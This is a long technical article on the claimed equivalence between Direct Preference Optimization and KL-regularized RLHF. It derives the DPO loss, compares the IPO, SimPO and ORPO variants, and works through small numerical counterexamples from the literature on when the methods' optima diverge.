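# Claimed equivalences between preference-optimization algorithms and how they fared in independent comparisons

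## The claim that offline preference losses and KL-regularized reinforcement learning reach the same policy

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Until 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a second model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with a single loss on stored comparisons, and proved that under certain assumptions the loss leads to the same final model as reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, spread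 quickly, and dozens of variants followed. Researchers have since argued over how widely the proof applies and whether it predicts much about training in practice.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a reason and a new date. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

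Before training on preference pairs, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the policy, $\pi_\theta$, which is the model being trained. A frozen copy serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, used to measure how far $\pi_\theta$ drifts. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, and here it means only a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, which are words or word fragments.

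Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and preference pairs contain no scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, fills the gap. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

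Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. In Zeng and colleagues' explanation of this curve, a rater perceives each reward with some random noise added and picks whichever response looks better. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formula follows exactly. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference because the formula uses only differences in reward, a property DPO depends on.

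The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically build it from the SFT model, with a new last layer that outputs one number, and fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. The last stage then trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

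averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separation. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little, or could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

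Most people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean the two stages together, training a reward model and then running KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used both stages to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. It alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several gradient updates on those samples, with a clip that removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%. PPO is fairly cumbersome for language models. Besides the policy, the reference and the reward model, it needs a critic, an extra model that estimates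 how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

The model that Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT by default was trained with an extra term in the objective, which kept it good at predicting its original training text. Retellings tend to omit this term. The equivalence with DPO concerns the plain objective above, without it.

### Deriving the DPO loss

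Fix one prompt. The quantity to maximize is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over responses. So divide it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and define

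$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled to sum to one.

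The formula was known before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work in reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues connect it to discrete choice theory, where it describes a decision maker who is penalized for departing from a default. The formula was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

The new move was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

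$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In the subtraction it cancels. With $h^*(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at response $y$, the preference probability becomes

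$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big)$$

What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two policies and no reward. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, so that the log-ratio becomes $h_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

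$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that people often mistakenly think DPO trains a policy instead of a reward model, when it fits a reward model and gives that model's optimal policy without a separate reinforcement learning step. Computing the loss takes a few subtractions of log-probabilities and a logistic function, and training requires no sampling from the model.

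Writing the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, without the $Z(x)$ term, excludes some reward functions but doesn't limit which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. Rafailov and colleagues group together all reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Functions in the same group imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each group contains exactly one function of the DPO form.

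### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{r}$ | Optimum $\pi^*$ | Implicit reward $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
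| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing it by $Z$ gives the optimum, about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward (0, 1 or 2) by $\log Z = 1.027$. The implicit rewards still differ from one response to the next by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, and preferences depend only on these differences.

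The KL penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on C. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39, below the reference policy's 0.70. The optimum scores 1.03. With $\beta = 10$, the optimum would be about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), close to the reference, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would give C a probability of 80%.

DPO starts instead from a very large number of comparisons, with no knowledge of the rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, C beats A in 88% of their comparisons. Each comparison moves the policy toward the winner, in proportion to the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite result. When the implicit gap between C and A is 2, the 88% of comparisons that C won have weight 0.12 and the 12% that A won have weight 0.88, so their effects cancel and the policy stops moving. The same balance sets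 the gaps between A and B and between B and C at 1. The only probabilities that have these gaps and sum to 1 are again (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

### Three later losses

DPO is an offline preference loss, meaning that a developer computes it on a fixed set of preference pairs without new sampling. Three other offline losses are often compared with it.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pulls the gap between the two log-ratios $h_\theta$ toward a fixed target, where DPO's loss always falls further as the gap widens:

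$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference policy, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and demands that the chosen one lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

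where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, by adding to the usual SFT loss on the chosen response a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

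where $P_\theta$ is the exponential of the average log-probability per token.

These methods use hyperparameter symbols inconsistently. In DPO and RLHF, $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference policy, as $\tau$ does in IPO. SimPO's formula has no reference policy, so its $\beta$ only scales the difference in scores. ORPO's $\lambda$ weights the preference term relative to the SFT term.

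SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy, so neither can be derived from the KL-regularized objective by the route above, and DPO's proof does not carry over to them. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO so that the training score would match what governs generation, having found that after DPO training only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with the higher average log-likelihood. They report that SimPO models stay close to the starting model anyway, and attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They observed this in particular runs, and it might not hold under a different configuration. Hong and colleagues based ORPO on the finding that supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses also raises the probability of rejected ones.

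### Three claims under one word

People say that preference methods are "equivalent" and mean at least three different things by it.

The derivation supports the claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", and later that "DPO and PPO optimize the same objective". Read literally, these statements go further than the proof, because the KL-regularized objective and the DPO loss are different functions that are optimized by the same policy. In the three-response example, a policy that never produces A and divides its probability between B and C in the optimal proportion, (0, 0.36, 0.64), has a KL-regularized score of 0.83, above the reference policy's 0.70. Its DPO loss is infinite, because A wins some comparisons and this policy gives A zero probability, while the reference policy's loss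 is 0.69 per pair. The two criteria therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, although they agree on the best one. Training runs that stop short of the optimum, as real ones do, may well end at different policies.

A stricter claim is that two offline losses are algebraically the same. This is true when renaming constants turns one into the other, so that they agree on every policy and every dataset, except perhaps for an overall scale or an added constant. Rafailov and colleagues asserted an identity between the DPO loss and the reward-model loss, through the change of variables. They could not have asserted one between DPO and IPO, SimPO or ORPO, which all came later.

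Algorithms can share a general objective and still reach different policies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that RLHF, DPO and IPO all maximize an objective of the same form: some increasing function of the probability of winning a comparison, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. This gives RLHF and DPO when the function is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and IPO when the function is the probability itself. For the preferences in the worked example, with $\tau = 1$ and opponents sampled from the reference policy, IPO's optimum is about (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), while DPO's is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

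A separate claim is that the two methods perform equally well in practice. Rafailov and colleagues went further, writing that DPO is "at least as effective as existing methods" for models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, they reported that it beat PPO at trading reward against KL divergence. That result cannot follow from the proof, because the methods would tie if both reached the shared optimum. DPO's win on that measure means that the PPO runs fell short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues explained that PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy unless something approximates the normalizing term, which DPO does not need. This is an argument about optimization, and a better PPO implementation could change the result. Nor would a tie on a benchmark show that the two methods had reached the same policy, since the benchmark may be too coarse to distinguish their policies.

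### What the derivation assumes

Rafailov and colleagues state some of the conditions for a shared optimum in their theorems. Inferring that training will produce the policy that minimizes the loss requires other conditions, which are left implicit.

- The Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences, with one reward function for all raters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the coincidence of optima needs less than this. It survives even if Bradley-Terry is false, as long as both methods fit it to the same preference distribution and the best fit has finite rewards. The shared policy then no longer corresponds to any true reward.
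- The reference policy gives every response a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is positive.
- The policy can be any probability distribution at all. Rafailov and colleagues state their derivation for a "general non-parametric policy class", whereas a real network has a fixed architecture and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.
- The comparisons are plentiful and cover the responses that matter. If no pair in the example had included B, the data would fix the ratio of C to A and leave B's share open.
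- RLHF and DPO use the same data, the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. This is less automatic than it sounds. Developers often reuse public preference data that came from some other model, and where that model is unavailable Rafailov and colleagues advise making a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.
- Both optimizers actually arrive at the minimum.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Whether it does depends on how good the reference policy is. The algebra above does not use this condition.

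## Mathematical conditions for DPO and reinforcement learning to agree

Some of the assumptions under which DPO and RLHF share an optimum matter much more than others, and a well-known counterexample breaks three of them at once. Examples with one prompt and two or three responses help separate the effects of these assumptions, because both optima are easy to compute by hand. RLHF here means the exact optimum of both its stages, so PPO causes none of the differences.

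### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss contains no term for a response that never appears in a preference pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) build on this in Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The theorem states that if a policy is optimal for a reward model that fits the preference data as well as possible, it also minimizes the DPO loss, and that the DPO loss has other minimizers too. The first part follows from the change of variables in DPO's derivation. It implies that if a fitted reward model contains an error that PPO can exploit, the policy that exploits it also minimizes the DPO loss.

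Xu and colleagues show that there are other minimizers with an example that has three responses and a dataset of one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so $a = 0.1$ gives the same loss as $a = 1$. With $a = 0.1$, the other 0.9 can go to $y_3$, a response that nobody rated. The RLHF optimum only rescales the reference probabilities, so $y_3$, which has reference probability zero, stays at zero.

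This example is unusual because the data omit a response, the reference policy gives that response zero probability, and the only pair has just one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a cleaner example in an appendix, which they state for the IPO loss but which also applies to DPO. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose that the comparisons are unlimited, the reward gap between the two is 1, and $\beta = 1$. DPO then requires only that $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2) = e$, about 2.72. The policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) both satisfy this, up to rounding.

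RLHF has the same problem in this version, because the comparisons don't determine the reward of $y_3$ either. A reward model that outputs (1, 0, 3.51) fits the data perfectly, and the RLHF optimum for that reward gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.90. In general, if the reference policy gives every response some probability and both models can represent any function, the two sets of policies in Theorem 4.1 are the same. The extra DPO minimizers in Xu and colleagues' example exist because the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax output never does.

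The methods can still differ in how they fill the gap. A reward model must score $y_3$, and both that score and the KL penalty apply when the policy samples $y_3$ during reinforcement learning. Under DPO, the probability of $y_3$ is a by-product of the network's parameters and the optimizer. With one adjustable logit per response, gradient descent from the reference policy would leave the logit of $y_3$ unchanged and stop at about (0.51, 0.19, 0.31). A reward table trained the same way from zero leads RLHF to the same policy. The loss therefore permits the 0.90, but simple training would not produce it. Neural networks are less predictable because responses share parameters. In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but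 PPO kept the probabilities of those responses low.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares how much coverage DPO and RLHF need for a performance guarantee, measured by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this ratio for every policy the model could represent, while RLHF's requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The resulting bound on RLHF's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is never worse than DPO's and can be much better. The weaker condition is enough for RLHF because, if the learned rewards span a range of width $R$, its optimum has a KL divergence of at most $R/\beta$ from the reference policy. With any larger divergence, the reference policy would score higher.

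These are upper bounds, and a worse bound does not necessarily mean a worse policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a bad policy can have an implicit reward close to the true one, but not that DPO would ever return such a policy. A small KL divergence does not fully protect RLHF either. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a response that had probability $e^{-100}$, the KL divergence is only about 0.94, while the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is about $e^{95}$. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF also fails when the reference policy covers the best policy and little else.

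### Pairs with only one label

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference is certain only if the reward gap is infinite. If $y_1$ wins every recorded comparison with $y_2$, and nothing else in the data limits the gap between their rewards, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The optimal policy then gives $y_2$ probability zero for any positive $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this to explain why DPO overfits, and their proof that DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum excludes this case by requiring finite rewards.

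The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when raters disagree overall. A response that 80% of raters prefer will win three out of three comparisons about half the time, and a pair with a single label is always unanimous. Adding more prompts does not fix this if each new pair also gets only one label.

IPO differs from DPO because its target for the gap is finite. If there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and $y_1$ is always preferred, IPO's optimum gives $y_1$ probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$. DPO's optimum gives $y_1$ a probability of 100% at both settings.

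An infinite reward would lead RLHF to the same bad policy, so the exact optima still agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize reward models and never fit them closely enough for it to happen. Suppose that reward training stops at a gap of 3. RLHF with a uniform reference then chooses $y_1$ 95% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 57% of the time at $\beta = 10$, so $\beta$ works as intended. But DPO would give the same policies if its training stopped when its implicit reward gap reached 3. The advantage they describe therefore depends on how long people train each model and how strongly they regularize it.

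In an experiment without early stopping, they compared three responses once per pair, with $a$ beating $b$ and $c$, and $b$ beating $c$, then trained small softmax policies for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to always choosing $a$ at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong.

They mention that three comparisons could also form a cycle, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, but set this case aside. Each pair again has one label, yet the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO's optimum is the reference policy. A pair whose labels all agree therefore sends the reward gap to infinity only when no chain of other comparisons leads back from the loser to the winner. If each response occurs in just one pair, there are no such chains, and only the network's shared parameters connect the pairs.

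### Preferences that no reward can explain

A cycle is an extreme case of preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Milder violations are easy to miss. If $f(y, y')$ is the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, the model requires

$$f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0$$

for any three responses, because each $f$ is a difference of two rewards and the differences cancel around the triangle. Suppose that raters choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C also 73% of the time. The ordering is perfectly consistent. But the log-odds are 1, 1 and 1, so the sum around the triangle is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and Bradley-Terry would have needed A to beat C 88% of the time.

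Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define the triangle-curl as the average square of this sum over random triples of responses. It is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward exists. They prove that DPO's excess loss is at most a term for the model's limited capacity plus a term for the triangle-curl. Under additional boundedness assumptions, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl. A larger network reduces only the capacity term.

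DPO and RLHF still agree in this case, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof does not require Bradley-Terry to be true. If each pair is compared equally often, both methods fit the example with the same compromise of 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C, and 80% for A over C. Switching from DPO to RLHF with an ordinary reward model would therefore leave the error unchanged.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

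Disagreement between the exact optima appears when the policy is a network of limited capacity. Gopalan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry data, minimizing the DPO loss is the same as minimizing

$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$, $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $p_\theta$ is the one implied by the policy's implicit reward, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes. DPO picks, from the reward functions that the policy can express, the one closest to the truth, and pairs with more comparisons count for more. If the policy can express the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts make no difference (provided that the comparisons connect all the responses). If it cannot, the policy depends on which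 pairs people happened to compare.

Their example has three responses with rewards (2, 3, 1) and a policy with one parameter,

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)$$

The reference policy is $\theta = 0$, which is uniform and has an expected reward of 2. The second response is the best, so $\theta$ should be negative. Suppose that almost all the data compare responses 1 and 3. The true reward gap between them is 1 and the implicit gap is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ is 0.5, the policy is (0.51, 0.19, 0.31), and the expected reward falls to 1.88. DPO fits the comparison between responses 1 and 3 correctly, but it lowers the probability of the best response because a single parameter controls all three probabilities.

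KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the true rewards moves $\theta$ the other way, to about $-0.33$. Gopalan and colleagues' formula for large $\beta$ gives $\theta = -0.25$, where the expected reward is 2.09, compared with 2.13 at the exact solution. The table shows the $\theta$ that DPO reaches with other data.

| Method and data ($\beta = 2$) | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
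|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| DPO, almost all pairs are 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.722 |
| DPO, almost all pairs are 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 2.09 | 2.052 |
| DPO, almost all pairs are 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 2.42 | 1.888 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.21 | 2.08 | 2.048 |
| KL-regularized RL with the true rewards | −0.33 | 2.13 | 2.055 |

When most of the pairs consist of 2 and 3, DPO earns the highest reward in the table but moves so far from the reference policy that, after the KL penalty, it scores lower than the reference policy itself. With balanced data, it comes close to the reinforcement learning optimum but doesn't reach it.

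The example assumes perfect optimization, unlimited data and a uniform reference policy, so poor coverage by the reference policy cannot explain the result. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage, which Song and colleagues had argued DPO needs, is not enough. They also note that RLHF can never lower the expected reward, on any policy class, if the reward model is accurate. That condition is demanding here because the reward model learns about response 2 only from the rare comparisons that include it. Unlimited data contain plenty of these, but a real dataset with the same imbalance might have too few for RLHF to estimate the response's reward reliably either.

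Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts the offsets to reward changes that leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least when $\beta$ is large. In the example, adding the same amount to responses 1 and 2, or any amount to response 3, has no effect on the large-$\beta$ solution. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) then split into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and offsets of (2.5, 2.5, 1), which gives $\theta = -0.25$ whatever the comparison counts. They tested AuxDPO by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 25.4% to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 31.7% for IPO. The gain fits their theory, but it could also have come from the offsets absorbing noise in the labels.

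### When the reward model is the weak part

Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy, but the reward model can be restricted instead. In an example with the same rewards (2, 3, 1), $\beta = 2$ and data on responses 1 and 3, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must output scores of the form $(u, -u, 0)$. The best fit is $u = 1$. RLHF then produces (0.51, 0.19, 0.31), the same bad policy as before, with an expected reward of 1.88. DPO has no separate reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it, and it reaches the true optimum, (0.31, 0.51, 0.19), with an expected reward of 2.32.

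Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyze all the combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimization, and score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Policy model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can represent the true reward | Can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Can represent the true reward | Too weak | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
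| Too weak | Can represent the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Too weak | Too weak, and able to express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Too weak | Too weak, but one can express more than the other | Either can win |

Sampling new pairs from the current policy, as online DPO does, helps in only some of these cases. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with a weak policy model in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss resemble the reinforcement learning objective. When the policy and reward models are weak in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO because it can fit the rewards of the current policy's responses.

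Shi and colleagues expect a language model's policy to fall short before a reward model of equal size does, because they argue that the policy's task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to assign a good probability to the first token, and the ideal value depends on an exponential average of the rewards of all that token's possible continuations under the reference policy. The argument is plausible, but it does not settle which model is the weaker one when their sizes are as unequal as InstructGPT's, whose largest policy had 175 billion parameters and whose reward model had 6 billion.

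They also claim an advantage for RLHF when both models are adequate and data are scarce. In their construction, a response has two tokens, and the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can therefore reach an error of order $k \log d / n$ from $n$ comparisons. DPO's target mixes the reward with the reference policy's behavior, so it depends on all $d$ features, and DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, these quantities are about $69/n$ and $1000/n$, ignoring constants.

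The smaller error requires a reward estimator limited to $k$ nonzero weights, which is hard to compute. Shi and colleagues' practical substitute has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, and at that sample size $d/n$ is below the substitute's guarantee. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for an idealized estimator, and it is unclear how much of that advantage carries over to ordinary reward-model training.

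Shi and colleagues also ran small tests on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when they gave the policy its full capacity and trained only the last layers of the reward model, and also when they weakened both models. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a trained reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. The direction of these results matches the theory, but the experimenters chose which model would be weak.

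### A reference policy that prefers the worse response

The extra condition that Yang and colleagues propose concerns the log-ratio $\delta = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy favors the chosen response. If $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap, the RLHF optimum satisfies

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data.

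A single pair is enough to test this. Let the reward gap be 1, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -2$, so that the reference policy gives the better response 12% and the worse one 88%. The RLHF optimum is $\delta^* = -1$, which raises the better response to 27%. It is still the less likely of the two, so the condition fails. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, the better response wins 73.1% of the comparisons, and the average DPO loss is

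$$-0.731 \log \sigma(\delta + 2) - 0.269 \log \sigma(-\delta - 2)$$

The minimum is where $\sigma(\delta + 2) = 0.731$, so $\delta = -1$. Both methods give the same policy, and the "only if" half of the theorem is false for data of this kind.

The proof, in their Appendix D.3, starts from the RLHF optimum, shifts a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and observes that the DPO loss falls. This is correct if the rejected response never wins. When it wins 26.9% of the time, those comparisons push back, and at $\delta = -1$ the two effects cancel. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. For one-way labels it would go through equally well with a good reference policy:

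| | $\delta_{\text{ref}} = 0$ (condition holds) | $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -2$ (condition fails) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum with the true reward | 1 | −1 |
| DPO optimum, 73% to 27% labels | 1 | −1 |
| DPO optimum, one-way labels | ∞ | ∞ |

Agreement in the table depends on the labels, not on the sign of $\delta^*$. The "if" half of the proof relies on Bradley-Terry frequencies, so the two halves of the theorem apply to different data. Remark D.1 in the same appendix cannot reconcile them. It lets each response appear at most once as a winner and once as a loser for a prompt, but Yang and colleagues introduce it for a later proof and call it a notational convention made without loss of generality. Limiting each pair to one label would be a substantive assumption, and it would again produce the infinite gaps that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described.

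The claim is partly correct. A sufficiently bad reference policy does leave the trained policy assigning a higher probability to the worse response, and the DPO loss does not reveal this. In the example with one-way labels, moving from $\delta = -2$ to $\delta = -1$ cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the rejected response still has a probability of 73%. Wills and colleagues similarly point out that a low DPO loss indicates that preferred responses have become more likely relative to their rivals than they were under the reference policy, but they may still be less likely than those rivals. RLHF shares this weakness, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, because the KL penalty ties its optimum to the same reference policy.

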